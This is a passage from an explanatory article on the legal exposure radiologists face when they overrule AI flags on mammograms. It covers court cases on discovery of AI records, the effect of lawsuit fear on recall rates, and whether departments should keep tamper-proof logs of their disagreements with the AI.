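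No court appears to have published a decision on whether a radiologist was negligent for overruling an AI that was right. One reason is that most malpractice cases settle privately, out of court, as Penn State notes. A recent Oregon case, which doesn't seem to have involved AI, shows how a settlement can keep a case from public view. Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass* reports that a jury found a radiologist negligent after a mass went unnoticed on a woman's scans two years in a row. Her husband had turned down several settlement offers. Accepting one would have ended the case without a verdict or an admission of fault, and stopped him from discussing it.

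Courts have begun to rule on who may see documents about medical AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When medical AI reaches court... who is responsible for the error?* describes two American examples from 2026. In March, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that families blame for ending cover for patients' care. In September, a Texas appeals court rejected a request from Acclarent, which makes a navigation system for sinus surgery, in a dispute over redactions in its documents. Neither case concerned radiology, and neither court decided whether the AI had harmed anyone, but the cases suggest that a hospital should expect a patient's lawyer to ask for its AI records.

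### Whether to keep the log

*Radiologist burnout* reports that more than 52% of respondents in a survey of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some people at the ECR session worried that their disagreements with AI could count against them. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, thinks radiologists do have an incentive to agree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

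Fear of a lawsuit can lead to needless tests. If it makes missing a flagged cancer seem three times as bad to the radiologist, the 2% recall threshold falls to about 0.7%. In the example with shared blind spots, an AI-only flag has a 0.9% chance of being right. The radiologist would therefore now recall all 667 flagged women to find 6 cancers, and the women would bear most of the burden of protecting the radiologist.

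Getting rid of the log would not remove the evidence, because the AI's output often survives elsewhere. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep it permanently with the images, though practice is not settled. In *The Reading Room Podcast*, Hall (2026) hosted a discussion among three breast radiologists about whether to store AI assessments in PACS at all. If a hospital stores the output but keeps no log, a lawyer can show the jury the AI's mark, and the radiologist has no record of having looked at the spot again or of why it seemed harmless.

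The law may also treat the department's analysis differently from an entry in a patient's record. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, but not the original medical record. A patient's lawyer may therefore be able to obtain the radiologist's reason for dismissing a mark if it is in the patient's record, even if the minutes of the learning meeting are protected. The department should take legal advice before deciding where to keep each.

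A log of disagreements creates the most legal risk for a department that ignores it. If the records had shown for two years that radiologists were wrongly dismissing marks on unchanged spots, and nobody had acted, a lawyer could argue that the hospital knew about the problem. If the log had led to a new rule after six months, the hospital could argue that it had responded. In the invented case, the most useful entry would be one the radiologist made on the day of the screen, recording a normal first reading, a second look at the left breast, and nothing visible at the mark. The system should prevent anyone from changing that entry later, because an explanation written after the biopsy would be unlikely to persuade anyone.
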